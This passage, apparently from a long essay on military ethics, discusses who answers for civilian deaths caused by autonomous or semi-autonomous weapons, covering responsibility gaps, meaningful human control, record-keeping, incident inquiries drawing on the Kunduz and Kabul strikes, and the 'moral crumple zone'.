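If nobody could estimate the risk, launching the munition was reckless, and the commander answers for that. If people measured the risk properly and kept it low, the commander answers for accepting it, though this may not deserve blame. If everyone reasonably but wrongly believed they had measured the risk, as with the faulty tracking unit, nobody is to blame. Nobody would be to blame either if a fin broke off an ordinary bomb and the bomb fell on the coach. If premise 1 ruled out every weapon that could kill someone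 through nobody's fault, it would rule out artillery. It needs weakening, perhaps to require only that somebody answer for the decision to use the weapon and for the care taken beforehand.

### Responsibility that several people share

Another reply is that people look for one responsible person when there are several. Lena Trabucco's three-part study, summarised in Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, divides human control among developers, commanders and operators. Developers choose the training data and design the display. Commanders set the area, the time and the permitted targets. Operators adjust the system to keep it within the commander's intent, watch what it does and stop it when necessary. She concludes that operators in some ways have the least control of the three.

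Her conclusion should worry anyone who would assign responsibility to whoever was at the screen. In *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, Bo makes the related argument that errors usually come from a linked series of human and machine failures, so comparing human mistakes with machine mistakes misses how errors arise.

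Sharing responsibility doesn't have to reduce each person's part. If the operator and the drone's crew member both see the coach and both have an abort button, each is fully responsible for not pressing it. But suppose an engineer leaves one type of vehicle out of the tests, an analyst delivers the map a day late, and a commander shortens the briefing by five minutes. Each can be responsible for a minor lapse while nobody is responsible for anything as serious as 30 deaths. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) notes that a person who helps cause an attack is criminally liable only if they also had the required mental state.

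Shared responsibility therefore answers Sparrow's argument only if somebody has the job of checking how the parts fit together. In the example, this is the commander, who approved the whole plan.

### A gap in proof or law

Some writers accept that people escape punishment but deny that the reason is a moral one. Spadaro reports that Heller considers the accountability gap overstated. The four coach cases mostly support him. The commander who gave one operator eight munitions is plainly to blame but is protected by the definition of a war crime, which legislators could supplement. The operator who saw the coach may escape punishment for lack of proof by claiming not to have noticed it.

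Better logs can help with proof, but DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) warns against confusing traceability with accountability. Even a perfect log wouldn't show whether the commander should have allowed the seeker near a road.

An organisation that wants to avoid blame can divide the work on an autonomous weapon so that nobody knows enough to be guilty. The responsibility-gap argument is right that this is a temptation, but it doesn't prove that autonomous weapons are always wrong.

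### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, aiming to ensure that someone can be held responsible for what a system does. The first, *tracking*, requires the whole system, including its people, to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The second, *tracing*, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and that others may hold that person morally responsible for its effects.

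Sparing civilians is a reason that should affect whether munition four completes its dive. The munition alone doesn't track that reason, because its seeker responds only to radar signals, but the munition and an attentive operator with time to abort do track it together. If the same operator has to supervise eight munitions, the system stops tracking it whenever two dive at once, so on this account control can be lost without any change in the machine.

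Tracing can hold when tracking fails. When the faulty tracking unit misled the seeker, the system attacked people whom everyone wanted to spare, but a commander still understood the munitions' tested limits and had accepted responsibility for using them. That commander owes the families an explanation even though no court would convict. Tracking can also hold when tracing fails, since an operator may reliably abort attacks while nobody in the unit understands why the seeker selects its targets.

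The tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons the system must respond to. A munition that perfectly follows the wishes of a commander who doesn't care about the coach responds to human reasons, but not good ones, so the law has to supply some of the reasons. Both conditions can also be met to different degrees, and the account sets no minimum.

Nayak and colleagues try to put a number on control, with illustrative weights. They score cyber weapons from 0 to 1 on how well the state understands the system, can predict it, can override it, has time to intervene and can audit it afterwards. Override carries 30% of the weight. By their own calculation, a system with perfect marks on the other four and only 0.60 for override would score

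0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.88

which clears their example threshold of 0.875. They therefore require a separate check on each part, and rightly so, because good records don't help an operator whose abort command fails.

Tracing is easier to test before launch. Somebody could ask the commander to explain, without notes, what might make one of the eight munitions kill the people in a coach, and who would stop it. If neither the commander nor anyone else on the team can answer, the tracing condition isn't met, and the unit can still keep the munitions on the ground.

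## Keeping records, investigating incidents and judging blame

If munition four hits the coach, the operator may honestly remember an empty road, while the drone's crew member honestly remembers calling out a warning. Whether anyone can find out who is right depends mostly on what the unit decided before the mission to record.

### What to record

Investigators need to rebuild the decision as each person faced it, so the munition's own log isn't enough.

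| Record | What it helps to establish | For the coach |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor input and machine output | Whether the machine misread what it received | Radar signal, pictures, library match and confidence score |
| Each person's screen | What that person could have noticed | Whether the coach was visible, how large it was and for how long |
| Authority | Who could decide at that moment | Which operator held munition four |
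| Warnings and replies | Who knew, and whom they told | The drone crew member's call |
| Limits in force | Whether the machine kept to the approved plan | Search area, time limit, mode and thresholds |
| Versions | Which machine the crew was really using | Software, settings and seeker library |
| Commands | Whether an order to stop arrived | When the abort was pressed, received and carried out |

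The operator's screens need to be recorded separately from the video itself, because software may crop the picture or cover part of it with another window. The coach can be clearly visible in the stored video even though the operator never had a chance to see it.

A log that records when a message was sent, but not when it arrived, can also mislead. On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). According to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016), a headquarters had emailed the hospital's location to the aircraft before take-off. An investigator who examined the computer found from the time stamps that the emails had arrived on the afternoon of 4 October, about 37 hours after the crew opened fire. A list of sent messages alone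 would have suggested that the crew knew where the hospital was.

All the clocks have to agree. The operator in the example had two seconds to spare, so small errors matter. If the ground station's clock is three seconds behind, an abort that came one second too late will look two seconds early. The system should set its clocks from a shared time signal and record how far each one drifts from it.

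A munition also destroys its own log when it explodes, so it has to transmit the log before impact. Jamming can prevent this in the cases investigators most want to understand. Storage is a much smaller problem, because the 57,600 pictures that the eight munitions might send in two hours would take up less than six gigabytes at 100 kilobytes each.

### Protecting the records

A common way to expose tampering is to chain the entries together:

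digest of entry n = H(entry n, digest of entry n − 1)

Here H is a function that turns any data into a short code, or digest, which changes completely if the data changes. Changing one entry therefore changes every digest after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the unit should send its latest digest to an outside body every minute or so. If anyone later forges an earlier entry, the recalculated digest won't match the one the outside body holds. The method can't show that an entry was accurate when it was recorded, because it protects a picture from an iced-up camera just as well as a clear one.

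Retention rules have to allow for late complaints. Lawfare's *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making* describes an American strike that killed dozens of civilians at Baghuz, Syria, during the Islamic State's last stand. The New York Times exposed it in November 2021, more than two years later. A force that deletes video after 90 days would have had no video left to examine. The Rome Statute sets no time limit on prosecutions, so the records of any strike suspected of killing civilians should be kept indefinitely. A complaint from outside the armed forces should be enough to stop deletion, and people whose conduct is in question should not be able to restart it.

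Secrecy is harder to deal with. The published Kunduz report has many of the clock times before the attack blacked out, so outsiders can follow the sequence of events but can't measure all the delays. Some secrecy is legitimate, since a full timeline could show an enemy how quickly a crew reacts. An independent reviewer with a security clearance could check whether each deletion protects a real secret or only prevents embarrassment. American courts-martial can also accept an unclassified summary in place of classified evidence.

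### What nobody can recover from a learning system

Investigators who have the exact model, settings and input can usually reproduce the output. They can then change the input to test which parts of it affected the output. If the seeker no longer reports a radar once they remove the signal from the coach's faulty tracking unit, the match depended on that signal.

Investigators still won't find the kind of reason a person could give. A trained model consists of millions of numbers, and none of them records why it classified a coach as a radar truck. Engineers often use heat maps to highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that some of these methods produced much the same map after the researchers had scrambled the model's learned numbers. Asking a language model to explain itself has a similar weakness, because the explanation is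 a new output, not a record of how the model produced the first one.

Even reproducing the output may be impossible if the system's memory changes or if it used a database that staff have since updated, unless the unit keeps copies of both as they were at the time. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the September congressional hearing that some AI systems may be hard to audit afterward, Military Times reports. He wanted policymakers to ask about this when they assess a system. That is sensible, particularly because the Geneva text no longer requires traceability. A force that can't reproduce a system's recommendations should be reluctant to use it near civilians.

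Responsibility is also harder to assign when software agents act for several organisations. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current technical protocols can establish that someone authorised an agent to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. The log therefore needs the name of the responsible person as well as the agent's credentials.

### The order of an inquiry

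An inquiry into the coach could go through five steps:

1. **Preserve the data.** Somebody outside the unit copies every log and recording, and the unit stops using that software version until investigators have a copy. Witnesses write down what they remember before they see the video, because the video will change their memories.
2. **Rebuild the timeline.** Investigators put the machine's events, the screens and the conversations on one clock, and mark the gaps instead of filling them with guesses.
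3. **Replay the case.** They feed the recorded input to the same software and check whether it produces the same match. If it doesn't, something in the record is missing.
4. **Test whether a competent person could have noticed and stopped the error.** Other trained operators see the same screens at the same speed.
5. **Trace the causes upward.** Investigators ask who decided on the staffing, the training, the equipment and the orders, and what those people knew.

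The fourth step only works if the volunteers don't know what is coming, so investigators should mix the case with ordinary dives. If 18 of 20 volunteers abort in time, the original operator needs to explain why they didn't, but if only four do, replacing that operator will achieve very little.

Reviewers who know the result judge more harshly. In 1991 Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to assess medical care in cases that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. The share of "appropriate" ratings was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. Officers reviewing an incident that killed thirty passengers would probably show a similar bias.

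The fifth step could continue indefinitely, since investigators can always find an earlier cause. They can reasonably stop at the point where nobody, with the information available at the time, could have made the error less likely by deciding differently. Under this rule, the investigation would cover the commander who assigned one operator to eight munitions, but probably not the official who founded the drone programme.

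### Kunduz and Kabul

The Kunduz gunship took off 69 minutes early, without its usual briefing. One of its communications systems failed on the way, and the crew then moved farther away to avoid a threat from the ground, which made the sensors less accurate. The coordinates for the intended target, a building that Afghan forces planned to enter, appeared to point to an empty field, so the crew looked for a large compound nearby and found the hospital.

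Later, a crew member checked the coordinates again from a better position and found the right building. The crew asked the controller on the ground for a description. He could see neither building and was passing on what Afghan partners had told him. His vague description also fitted the hospital, so the crew went back to targeting the hospital. One minute before firing, they sent its coordinates to a headquarters, where nobody plotted them or read them back.

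The crew had watched the hospital for 68 minutes and seen no hostile act before they fired 211 rounds in 30 minutes. According to the *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* by CENTCOM, the US command responsible for the region, warnings reached American officials from 2.19 a.m., 11 minutes after the first shot, but the firing didn't stop until about 2.38. One operations centre called the aircraft to ask about its target but didn't order a cease-fire, and the crew kept firing for another eight minutes.

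A drone crew killed an aid worker and nine other civilians in Kabul on 29 August 2021 after mistaking his car for one carrying Islamic State fighters and explosives. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) quotes the Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, who blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes.

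| | Kunduz, 2015 | Kabul, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | At least 30 according to the inquiry; MSF later reported 42 | 10, including seven children |
| Investigators | Three generals from outside Afghanistan, appointed by the US commander there | The Air Force's inspector general |
| Witnesses | More than 65 | 29 |
| Legal finding | Some people broke the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, but this wasn't called a war crime | No violation of law |
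| Consequences | Administrative measures against 16 people, no criminal charges | The inquiry recommended no discipline; nobody was punished |
| Public record | Redacted report | Full report classified |

*Pentagon disciplines 16 for deadly attack on Doctors Without Borders hospital* (Los Angeles Times, 2016) lists the penalties for the Kunduz attack. One officer lost his command and had to leave Afghanistan, seven people received letters of reprimand, six went to counselling and two to retraining. CENTCOM (2016) says that one of the 16 was a general, and that senior commanders chose administrative measures because the errors were unintentional and equipment failures had contributed to them.

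Said called the Kabul strike "an honest mistake" (Stars and Stripes, 2021). The Hill's *Pentagon review finds no criminal negligence in Afghan drone strike* reports that he left any discipline to commanders. In December 2021 Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted recommendations from two senior commanders that included no punishments.

The different outcomes are partly defensible. The Kunduz investigators found that people had broken rules they were supposed to know, while Said found that the Kabul crew had acted reasonably on a false belief. But outsiders can't check the judgement behind Said's conclusion. Kaufman and Liebermann, in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*, report evidence that children were at the site two minutes before the launch. Said told reporters that analysts could easily have missed the child on the video, according to The Washington Times (2021).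 He may well be right, and a replay with analysts who didn't know the outcome would have tested his claim.

Officials in both inquiries were also cautious about wider causes. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, rejected most of the Kunduz investigators' general findings as "unrelated to the proximate cause", meaning the immediate cause. He also replaced many of their recommendations with his own, which included reviews after every strike on a building and clearer rules for using the no-strike list, the database of protected sites. But his headquarters was one of the headquarters that had received the hospital's coordinates, so someone else should have decided which causes counted. After Kabul, Said repeatedly warned against drawing conclusions about the whole drone programme from one unusual strike. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program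 After the Kabul Strike* objects that his account raises profound questions about the programme's methods.

### A fairness test for blaming the supervisor

Before blaming a supervisor for failing to stop an attack, investigators should ask whether the supervisor had the information, time, means, training and authority to stop it. The table compares the operator who had to handle two dives six seconds apart with the commander of the Kunduz gunship.

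| Did this person have... | Overloaded operator | Kunduz aircraft commander |
|---|---|---|
| Information? | Yes, the coach was on camera | Partly: the no-strike list wasn't on board, but the crew could have asked for it by radio |
| Time? | No, the first dive took all of it | Yes, 68 minutes |
| Means? | Yes, an abort button | Yes, the crew could hold its fire |
| Training? | Yes | Partly: more than 9,000 people received extra training on the rules afterwards |
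| Authority? | Yes | Yes, the crew needed the commander's consent to fire |

If any answer is a clear "no", the supervisor should normally not be blamed for failing to stop the attack, unless they caused the problem, for example by muting an alarm or leaving the seat. The inquiry should then ask who was responsible for the missing item. In the case of the overloaded operator, that is the commander who refused the staff's request for three operators.

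An answer of "partly" lessens the blame without removing it. The gunship's commander was sent up without the usual information, but also had an hour to notice that it was missing. The investigators concluded that the crew should have contacted its operations centre for the no-strike list.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for what happens when inquiries skip these questions. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human can take the blame even if they had little control over what happened, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

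One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which official accounts put much of the blame on the operators. A light in the control room had gone out when the system commanded a valve to close. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude. The operators and pilots made real mistakes, but other people had designed the conditions that made those mistakes likely.

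A human on the loop can easily become a crumple zone, because an official can truthfully say that a trained operator was supervising all eight munitions and had a working abort button. The Geneva drafts may unintentionally add to this risk. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), from a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, welcomed the principle that responsibility can't be transferred to machines. That principle doesn't settle which person should be responsible, and the operator is the easiest to find. The coalition added that accountability is meaningful only where people have meaningful control, which is close to the fairness test.

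Elish argues from case studies, which show a tendency but don't measure how common it is. In Kunduz, however, blame spread well beyond the aircrew.

### How people assign blame

Edmond Awad and colleagues tested something close to Elish's idea in 2020, using stories about crashes in cars that a person and a computer drove together. Participants mostly blamed the driver who made a mistake when only one did, but they blamed the computer less than the person when both did.

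People seem to assign blame differently when weapons act alone. Markus Kneer and Markus Christen asked people in the United States, Japan and Germany about Sparrow's example of an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Participants were quite willing to hold the machine morally responsible and partly excused the humans involved. In an earlier survey by Lilia Moshkina and Ronald Arkin, respondents shifted responsibility from the soldier towards the robot and its makers as the soldier's control decreased.

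An operator who shares control with a machine may get too much of the blame, while a commander who sends out a fully autonomous weapon may get too little, and blaming the machine does not help the victims' families.

Bertram Malle and colleagues found another bias relevant to the right to stop an attack. In their story, a drone pilot had to choose between launching a strike that might kill a child and cancelling it, which risked a terrorist attack. People blamed a human pilot more for cancelling than for launching, perhaps because superiors had already approved the strike. An operator may therefore expect more criticism for a mistaken abort than for a mistaken attack.

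These are mostly ordinary people reading short stories, whereas a military board has weeks of evidence. But its members start with much the same intuitions, and their reports also have to convince the public.

### Does excusing operators weaken discipline?

A commander might reply that operators have less reason to watch a screen if they expect an inquiry to blame its design, and that everyone will have an excuse if inquiries trace every failure to the organisation. Armed forces depend on people doing dull and dangerous jobs properly when nobody is checking, and fear of punishment helps keep standards up.

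The objection is right about deliberate choices. An operator who leaves the seat, mutes an alarm or lies about a check should expect punishment, because the next operator can choose to behave differently. Punishment does much less to prevent lapses that happen despite real effort. Mackworth's servicemen missed signals they were trying to see, and threats wouldn't have restored the attention they lost after half an hour.

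The fairness test also leaves plenty of room for discipline. A supervisor who has all five things and lets the dive continue has no excuse, and investigators can use the same questions to identify a superior who withheld one of them. A force that punishes only the person at the screen is lenient with commanders, who learn that they can understaff a mission at no risk to themselves.

### The offices that learn from civilian harm

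Someone has to collect what separate inquiries find, or each unit will repeat the others' mistakes. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan for this, with 133 actions under 11 objectives, due by the end of September 2025. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) reported on 13 May that the department had not fully carried out any of the 11 objectives.

The plan was progressing until February 2025. The report's main text lists seven objectives as mostly complete and four as partly complete by then, although its appendix lists six and five. That month the acting policy chief and the secretary of the Army proposed closing or sharply cutting the centre that trains staff and studies civilian harm. The defence secretary had not announced a decision by April 2026, but much of the work had stopped anyway. The senior steering committee had not met since December 2024, and many specialists had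 left or moved to other jobs.

Investigators lose most from the Army's decision to stop funding a shared database of civilian-harm incidents. The database was due to start operating in October 2025, though user tests had found it still unusable. Even before the cuts, few commands had practised using the teams that assess reports of harm, and the Joint Staff had set no standard list of questions for the teams to answer or sources for them to consult.

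The Department of Defense Inspector General concluded that the department "may not comply" with a policy that federal law requires. Elbridge Colby, the department's policy chief, said it did not need a plan to ensure compliance because it had appointed the official the law calls for and the centre still had full-time staff. The inspector general replied that the law also assigns work to the official and the centre, and left both recommendations open.

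The evaluators did their fieldwork before the war on Iran and measured progress on a plan, so their report can't show that the cuts caused any particular strike. The Intercept (2026) reported that a former head of harm assessments at the centre called the report a "whitewash", and that ten Democratic lawmakers wrote in July that the cuts had left the Pentagon unable to comply with the law.

Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report*, written by a staff member of the advocacy group CIVIC, gives an example of how much a small team can investigate. Admiral Cooper told senators that his command hadn't looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools in Iran. Five days later he told a House committee that he and his team had spent the weekend reviewing the reports, and that only the strike on the Minab school matched an American attack. If one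 team reviewed 40 cases in turn for 48 hours without a break, it would have 72 minutes for each, while the Kunduz investigators took more than three weeks to investigate one.

Some checks shouldn't wait for a complaint. Lawfare proposes auditing strikes afterwards, because units had avoided the full targeting process by describing attacks as self-defence. The ground force justified the Kunduz attack in this way, although the Afghan troops the attack was meant to protect were nine kilometres from their objective and facing no threat. If a unit mislabels 20 strikes and auditors examine a random 10% of all its strikes, they have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of catching at least one of the mislabelled strikes.

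Audits could also establish how often AI contributes to wrong strikes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International told the September hearing that the military has limited ability to determine this, and proposed adding AI involvement to the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties. Such reporting would require every strike record to show whether software proposed the target.

### Separating safety from discipline

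Suppose the operator missed the coach because he was reading a message on another screen. If he admits it, the unit can ban messages during a dive. But if admitting it may end his career, he will probably say he was watching the road, and the next operator will have the same distraction.

The Kunduz investigators had to explain the attack, draw lessons from it and make recommendations about holding leaders accountable. They also had to warn anyone they suspected of a crime about the right to stay silent. A witness who spoke frankly about a mistake was therefore helping to decide who would be among the 16 people held accountable.

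Civil aviation separates the two purposes. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international flight, a safety investigation exists only to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Police, courts and employers conduct their own inquiries. The US Air Force does something similar with its crashes:

1. A safety board investigates first and can promise witnesses that nobody will use their statements to discipline them.
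2. A separate accident board, with different members, produces a report for the public and for any legal action.
3. The second board receives the physical evidence, flight data and recordings from the first, but has to interview the witnesses itself.

The promise protects only what a person says, so if the screen recording shows a message open during the dive, the disciplinary inquiry can still use the recording. Good logs therefore reduce the conflict, because accountability no longer depends on a confession.

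Leniency in aviation also has limits. American pilots who report their own mistakes within ten days to a confidential NASA system can usually avoid a penalty, unless the act was deliberate or criminal or led to an accident.

The arrangement would need changes to suit attacks that kill civilians. Aircrew usually share their passengers' danger and want to know what went wrong in a crash, whereas the people killed in an air strike are often foreigners, and the force that killed them controls nearly all the evidence. Doctors Without Borders (MSF) says it could read the Kunduz report only on the day of its public release. A confidential safety inquiry could easily become another way to withhold information from victims' families.

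States also have a duty to investigate suspected war crimes, so a safety board shouldn't be able to promise immunity for them. If the first evidence suggests that an operator deliberately let a dive continue, criminal investigators should interview that operator while the safety board works from the logs and fixes anything urgent. The Kunduz team sent its first recommendations after a week, well before its final report. Whichever inquiry finishes first should give the families the full factual timeline, withholding only the witnesses' confidential statements.
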